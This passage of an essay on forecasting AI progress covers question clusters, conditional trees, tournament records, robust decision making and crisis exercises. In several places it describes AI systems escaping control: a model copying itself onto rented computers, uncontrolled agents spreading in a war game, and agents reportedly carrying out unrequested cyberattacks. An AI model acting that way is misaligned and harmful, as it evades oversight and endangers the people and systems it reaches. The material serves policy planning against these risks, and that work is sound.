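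Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Faster progress in AI capabilities would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

### Question clusters and conditional trees

A probability for a whole scenario is hard to act on. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official told that an event has a 20 per cent chance learns little about whether any policy would change that chance. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested in 2020 that planners break each scenario into a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would show whether it was beginning to happen. In one of their examples, China dominates the world by 2050. Nobody can score that for decades, but forecasters could immediately forecast whether China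 would take control of a disputed island by the end of the year, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and when its state broadcaster would overtake Voice of America among African audiences.

Each question has to be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. The questions should also cover different subjects, so that one misleading event cannot determine the overall conclusion. Planners can learn from the forecasts before any question resolves. If forecasters raise the chance of a Chinese takeover of the island from 10 to 20 per cent, the navy can already use that in its planning. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman turn the idea into a five-step routine for government planners, in which analysts return to the scenarios whenever a question resolves in a surprising way.

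Clusters still depend on someone choosing good questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find them. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which earlier events would substantially change that probability. An event could depend on an earlier one, which gives the method its tree shape. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the risk would change if it did or did not happen.

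A question's value depends on the size of the change and also on the chance of seeing it. Suppose a forecaster gives some disaster a 10 per cent chance. One warning sign would raise this to 50 per cent, but has only a 2 per cent chance of appearing. Its absence would lower the figure to about 9.2 per cent, so the expected change is:

0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 0.8 ≈ 1.6 points

Another sign has an even chance of appearing. The estimate would rise to 15 per cent if it appeared and fall to 5 per cent if it did not. The expected change is 5 points, so the question about this less dramatic sign is about three times as useful.

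McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this measure. They compared 13 tree questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. One of the best was whether AI systems would seriously restrict many people's rights or access to services by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for over a year. For questions resolving by 2030, the average tree question was nine times as informative as the average popular one. But these ratings came from only eight people and measure how far those people expected to change their minds. Nobody can check those expectations until the questions resolve.

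The process was also slow, requiring more than 20 interviews and 75 sets of written rules. AI may greatly reduce the work involved. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test. De Neufville thinks these systems may be most useful for answering a decision maker's many follow-up questions, such as what would make an outcome more likely.

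### Updating the weights after one result

Suppose that in February 2026 a planner adopted the economists' probabilities as weights for the three scenarios. The planner then chose an indicator, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year. These are seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, only one of which mathematicians had solved. The planner judged, purely for illustration, that this had a 5 per cent chance in a world heading for slow progress, 20 per cent in a moderate one and 50 per cent in a rapid one. The rule for updating is:

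new weight = old weight × chance of the event in that scenario ÷ overall chance of the event

The overall chance is 0.39 × 0.05 + 0.47 × 0.20 + 0.14 × 0.50, or about 18 per cent.

| Scenario | Old weight | Chance of the event | New weight if it happens | New weight if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 5% | 11% | 45% |
| Moderate | 47% | 20% | 51% | 46% |
| Rapid | 14% | 50% | 38% | 9% |

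The planner can check the 18 per cent against a separate estimate of the chance of such a solution. If that estimate were 3 per cent, either the weights or the chances within the scenarios would need to change. The planner should also write these numbers down before the event.

AI solved one of the problems in September, which raises the weight on rapid progress to 38 per cent. In November AI produced a proof of a second, the Riemann hypothesis. Applying the same chances again would raise the weight to 64 per cent, which is too much, because a system that can solve one such problem may well solve another in any of the three worlds. If the chances of a second success in those worlds are 70, 80 and 90 per cent, the weight rises only to 41 per cent. The planner would now learn more from a question about robots or customer service than from a third theorem.

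If the economists' medians are treated as averages, increasing the weight on rapid progress from 14 to 38 per cent raises expected growth up to 2029 only slightly, from 2.5 to roughly 2.7 per cent. Someone who accepts Davidson's account of how capable AI would affect growth would change their forecast far more after the same event.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the longest record. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters spent four months on questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Hadshar says the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

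The next table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

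One mistaken belief about language models could have caused all four failures, so they are not independent. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general habit of expecting too little change can't explain both this error and the four earlier ones.

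Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term risks to trust. They found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the resolved questions and how worried they were about extinction.

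### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The website AI Digest ran a survey for 2025 that drew on 421 people who followed AI closely. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results and found that the participants' forecasts of test scores were mostly close or too low.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
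| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

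Participants overestimated only one of the five test scores, the one for programming. Epoch AI was most struck by the revenue forecasts, which were too low by almost half. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

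These participants probably did well on the tests because they knew the recent trends, not because they expected human-level AI soon. Those who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the institute's panel, compared a wider set of forecasts with events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimated that someone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. AI 2027, with its pace of 70 to 90 per cent, was among the most accurate forecasts he considered.

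Todd had predicted fast progress himself, so he has a stake in the comparison, but the outcomes are easy to check. The panel's median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent on FrontierMath by 2030, and it reached 94 per cent in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

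AI nearly reached one of the panel's forecasts before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

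Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose about twice as much over nine months as the experts' did. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. So the superforecasters' past slowness on AI is a poor guide to which group will be slower next time.

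### Mathematics

The largest misses were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

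The researchers' median of 2054 left some chance of an earlier solution. If they had thought a solution equally likely in every year, an even chance within 30 years would imply about a 4 per cent chance in the first 21 months. Events with a 4 per cent chance sometimes happen, but other forecasters were surprised too. In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30 per cent or less. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted a success of this kind in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". One correct prediction, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence of how well Schmidt would forecast other questions.

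Todd had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. This was reasonable, because a high test score shows that a system can find an answer somebody has already found, and until 2026 there was little evidence about how far this ability would carry over to famous open problems.

Davidson's figure for mathematical conjectures would not have given much warning either. He put the chance that an open conjecture is solved in the next year at about 1 in 170. For the six open Millennium problems, this implies about a 7 per cent chance of at least one solution between December 2024 and November 2026, and about a 0.2 per cent chance of two. But that rate describes how quickly human mathematicians solve problems, and the cause behind it changed once AI could work on them too.

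### Where caution was right

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. Productivity growth is at the low end of its recent range. Forecasters who expected a surge of public concern about AI in 2025 were wrong. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. That was too early, at least if he meant surpassing people at everything.

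The correct GDP forecasts deserve only modest credit, because people who expect explosive growth later in the decade made them too. In the terms of the conditional trees, GDP in 2026 was a low-value question. The economists' forecast of 3.3 per cent growth under rapid AI progress would be a much better test, but it covers the years to 2029 and applies only if progress is that fast.

### The outside view or the wrong reference class?

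Some of the misses came from ignoring base rates. In the 2025 survey, people who gave reasons for their low forecasts on the hacking test often relied on inside-view arguments, such as the test's difficulty or a guess that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, and did not extend the trend in past results. A forecaster who took past tests as the reference class would have done better on FrontierMath as well. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading AI tests often come close to the maximum within two years of release. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2 per cent at the end of 2024 to 94 per cent in September 2026.

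Other misses came from following standard outside-view advice. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Flyvbjerg similarly advises railway planners to adjust optimistic estimates towards the average of past projects. That works when the new case comes from the same population as the old ones, but in AI the recent trend predicted progress better than the longer record did.

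The record is therefore strongest as evidence against using slow reference classes, such as the history of human mathematics or AI's progress before 2024. It is also evidence against assuming that skill in forecasting elections and wars carries over to AI. It doesn't show that forecasters should abandon past cases, since mechanically extending a trend worked at least as well in the tournament as the judgment of skilled individuals.

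But blaming the reference class after every miss is too easy a defence of the outside view. Somebody can always find a class that would have given the right answer, as with the two-year life of AI tests, and a method credited with every class its users might have chosen can never fail. Forecasters could avoid this by naming their reference class and its prediction in advance, alongside their own estimate. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, so the defenders of each reference class still have time to publish their own figures. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent.

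## Choosing policies when the scenarios disagree

The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and governments will have to pass several budgets before then. A policy that suits slow progress in AI could be disastrous in a takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. But officials can sometimes choose a good policy without knowing which future is coming, by finding one that does acceptably well in many possible futures. Planners call such a policy robust, even if it isn't the best choice in any of them.

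### RAND's advice on using forecasts

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, rather than to settle on a date. They also want forecasters to estimate how far a particular investment or treaty would move the expected date, since officials can act on those estimates.

The researchers rated six kinds of evidence about where AI is heading.

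| Evidence | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power available for training | High | AI needs it, but it does not guarantee progress |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| The shift of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters are not a representative group |
| Scaling laws, the regular link between computing power, data and performance | Medium | The link may break if methods change |
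| Specific dates for AGI | Low | Nobody has a track record |
| Forecasts of GDP and jobs | Low | Experts disagree about how AI will spread |

The ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. The high rating for shifting forecasts still seems generous. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so many of them could make the same mistake.

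GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the review's text from the lead researcher's outlines, and the human researchers corrected the drafts. They found errors including references to papers that did not exist, outdated facts and overconfident summaries. They checked every citation and noticed no consistent bias. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict, but three of those companies made the models that drafted the review.

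### When to change course

A common argument for acting early is that too little preparation would do far more harm than too much. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this, but point out that early regulation can do harm that is easy to miss. It can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Taken to an extreme, the argument would justify almost any spending on safety. They therefore prioritise what a government would want on any timeline, such as technical staff, the ability to test AI systems and regular contact with other governments.

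Other policies need a trigger, and the right trigger depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in the laboratory, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for changes in jobs and wages, though the government has to build the benefit system years ahead. Support for research, by contrast, should continue regardless of the forecasts.

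One of their triggers for abandoning long timelines is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, which may happen soon. A two-week project takes a person about 80 hours. METR's latest figure is 27 hours at a 50 per cent success rate. If that figure keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours around May 2027. An AI that succeeds half the time in a test isn't yet dependable at work, but a department whose plans assume AGI after 2040 should already be drafting an alternative.

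Sarma and colleagues advise against tripwires that automatically trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. But with so much flexibility, a government can always find a reason to wait. It could reduce that risk by committing in advance to a formal review, with a named minister and a deadline, while leaving the response open.

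### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a more formal method, robust decision making. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that it uses computers to reach better decisions, not better predictions. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) notes that analysts usually build a model to describe one best-estimate future. In robust decision making, they instead run each strategy through a very large number of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. Those conditions become the scenarios. Shell's planners, by contrast, wrote their scenarios first and then asked what the company should do.

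In this invented example, a government faces three possible futures. It can wait, build capacity (hire experts, test AI systems, write crisis plans) or prepare all-out, as if for an emergency. The numbers show how well each policy would turn out in each future, and higher is better.

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| Build capacity | 7 | 7 | 0 |
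| Prepare all-out | 0 | 5 | 6 |

One way to compare the policies is by regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. In a takeoff, all-out preparation gives the best result, 6. Waiting gives −20, so its regret is 26.

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 26 | 26 |
| Build capacity | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
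| Prepare all-out | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Building capacity has the smallest maximum regret, so by this test it is the robust choice. The government can reach that conclusion without agreeing on how likely each scenario is.

Probabilities still matter if the government cares about the average result as well as the worst mistake. Let *s*, *c* and *t* be the probabilities of slow progress, continued progress and takeoff. Waiting has a higher expected payoff than building capacity if:

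10*s* + 4*c* − 20*t* > 7*s* + 7*c*

which simplifies to:

*s* > *c* + 6.67*t*

Each percentage point of probability on takeoff therefore counts as much against waiting as 6.67 points on continued progress. If takeoff has a 5 per cent chance, waiting is justified only if the chance of slow progress is above 64 per cent. Once the chance of takeoff exceeds about 13 per cent, waiting is the worse choice however the remaining probability is divided. Two ministers who put the chance of takeoff at 20 and 50 per cent can therefore both reject waiting without settling their disagreement.

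They may not agree on what to do instead. All-out preparation beats building capacity on average if 6*t* is greater than 7*s* + 2*c*. That is never true when the chance of takeoff is below 25 per cent, and always true when it is above 54 per cent. In between, the answer depends on how likely slow progress is. The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios that economists judged for the Forecasting Research Institute can stand in loosely for these three futures. With the economists' probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 per cent, building capacity has an expected payoff of 6.0, against 3.2 for all-out preparation and 3.0 for waiting. The planner in the earlier example moved to 11, 51 and 38 per cent after AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem. With those probabilities, all-out preparation is slightly ahead of building capacity, by 4.8 to 4.3. One piece of news can therefore change which policy is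 best on average without changing which policy is robust.

The robust choice depends instead on the payoffs, which are also guesses. Sarma and colleagues warn that under the shortest timelines many preparations would not be ready in time. If building capacity scored −5 in a takeoff instead of 0, its largest regret would be 11 and all-out preparation would become the robust choice. The choice also depends on which futures the planner includes. If the planner left out takeoff as implausible, waiting and building capacity would tie, each with a largest regret of 3.

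### From scenarios to capabilities

"Building capacity" is too vague to put in a budget. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to work out from many scenarios which powers and skills a government would need. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can find out who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down, even if they don't know how likely the event is.

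The researchers think governments rely too much on ranking risks by likelihood. Influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with Covid-19. Britain's security risk assessment also excludes new risks more than two years ahead.

Their method has three steps:

1. Build a library of crises. The team chose four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind it picked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers.
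2. Rate each government capability against each crisis. Raters judge whether the crisis calls for it, whether officials could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.
3. Apply a decision rule. A government might want capabilities that help in the most scenarios without backfiring, or only those that would decisively change the outcome, or insurance against the very worst cases.

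In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Most rules gave nearly the same ranking, with the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries near the top. If a full study confirmed this, governments could start work on these capabilities before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But the rule that counted only decisive capabilities gave a different ranking. Mobilising institutions, for example through a coordinating committee, helps a little in almost every crisis, but it was decisive in just 4 per cent of scenarios. The power to cut off AI systems already in use was decisive in 32 per cent.

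Some capabilities also help only in combination. In one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government with 11 of those 12 might still fail. Adding one capability a year, in order of rank, could then leave the country unprotected until the last of the 12 was in place.

Mengesha and colleagues criticise the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* for exploring possible worlds without working out what the government must be able to do in them. That description is fair, but GO-Science designed the scenarios for departments to test their own policies against. The two sets of scenarios can be used together, since Mengesha's team judged that every crisis in its library could occur, at least in a weaker form, in two or more of the five British worlds. But most of the crises fit Take-Off far better than Slow Burn, so an official who expects slow progress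 has less reason to accept the list.

The pilot is too small to settle any spending. At most two people rated each capability, and the method doesn't compare what capabilities cost or specify when to invest in them. Giving every scenario equal weight isn't neutral either, because the result then depends on which scenarios are included. In an American exercise, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorism. The researchers call their broadest rule "no-regret", but building capacity had a regret of 3 under slow progress in the example above, because the money could have gone elsewhere. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by the think-tank writers Fist, Khan and colleagues, uses a more accurate term.

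### Scenario scrutiny

A policy can score well in a table because nobody has asked how it would work. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story is ignoring an obvious opportunity. This method examines one plan closely rather than exploring many futures, as ordinary scenario planning does.

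One proposal is to retrain workers whom AI replaces. In a scenario where AI learns to do all office work, a displaced accountant trains as an electrician. The writer then has to say how many electricians the country needs and how long millions of automated researchers would take to build robots that can do wiring. The proposal relies on a comparison with earlier machines, which could not also do the jobs that displaced workers moved into.

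Another example is the goal of reaching AGI before China, which isn't a strategy unless its advocates can say what the American government would do with its lead. With a one-year lead, the government might sabotage Chinese projects, negotiate from strength or simply enjoy the economic growth, and each choice would provoke a different Chinese response.

In an early version of the story that became *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the technology to check that both were complying did not exist. The writers noticed this flaw and added a crash programme to develop the technology, which changed what they thought governments should do first.

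A story can more easily expose a missing step than show that a policy is bad, because the author chooses the story. The AI Futures Project argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in the world of AI 2027, where a company racing a Chinese rival must decide whether to keep using a system it doesn't trust. In a story about criminals misusing AI, courts would still work and liability might help a great deal. Retraining fails if AI does all office work, but in the British Transformation Economy scenario half of the replaced workers find new jobs, and training could raise that share.

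The group recognises this limit and recommends policies that would also work in other plausible worlds. It compares a successful story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but is not enough to win the contract. It also warns that writing a story in detail can make the author too confident in it, a warning consistent with experiments on the conjunction fallacy. One reader objected to the assumption that governments follow their incentives, since leaders sometimes act on pride or whim. A writer can allow for this by changing one leader's decision and checking whether the policy still works.

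### Rehearsing a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, other people make those decisions, so the author no longer controls the whole story. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*. A typical session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players. In many sessions, the players act as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to the president.

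*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which begins with a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's computers. Before they knew this, players who suspected China wanted responses that were incompatible with those wanted by players who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI. The players concluded that the government needed a way to identify an attacker quickly, backup systems for water, power and communications, and a response plan written before the crisis.

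Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, which produced a different disagreement. Players hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company says it has already done so and wants government support. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. All the players had received the same briefing, so better information about China's programme would not have settled the argument on its own.

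These exercises help show what officials would want to know, but they are of little use for predicting how a real crisis would unfold. RAND's designers decide that the cause of the cyberattack becomes clear after a week, but in reality the cause might take months to emerge, or never emerge. The players' request for a response plan is also weak evidence that such an attack is likely, since anyone placed in that scenario would want one. Running more exercises helps with a different problem, the influence of a few strong personalities. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus.

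### Forecasts that change the outcome

People can react to a forecast about AI in ways that make it more or less likely to come true. Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that affected its own outcome. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies came to use the trend as a timetable, and each invested enough to keep up because it expected its rivals to do the same. Moore himself, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The law's accuracy is partly due to this coordination, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for extrapolating technological trends that nobody has adopted as a target.

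A forecast of danger can have the opposite effect. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress. AI was speeding up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended).

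The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Most progress toward those capabilities continues during the six weeks because Anthropic's other research goes on. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a delay can erase much of one company's lead while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

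A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans. The company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Outsiders can't easily check what it would otherwise have done, which is a problem for any claim that a warning changed events.

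Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The paper used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so its result does not independently confirm Lifland's. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide an extra year or two.

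The payoff table above can mislead if policies change which future arrives. Suppose all-out preparation includes a crash programme to build AI, which raises the chance of takeoff from 14 to 30 per cent and lowers the chance of slow progress by the same amount. The policy's expected payoff rises from 3.2 to 4.2, so the government appears to gain by making the emergency it prepared for more likely. The error is to treat payoffs that measure how well a policy suits each future as measures of how good that future is. Planners can avoid it by estimating separate probabilities for each policy and scoring the whole outcome, including the harm a takeoff would do even to a well-prepared country.

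Forecasters also need to prevent a slowdown from becoming an excuse. In setting its dates, the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so it could blame a missed date on Anthropic's caution. Lifland's estimate of a two- or three-day delay makes it hard to excuse an error of a year this way. Other forecasters could likewise publish, with each date, how far a slowdown of a given length would move it.
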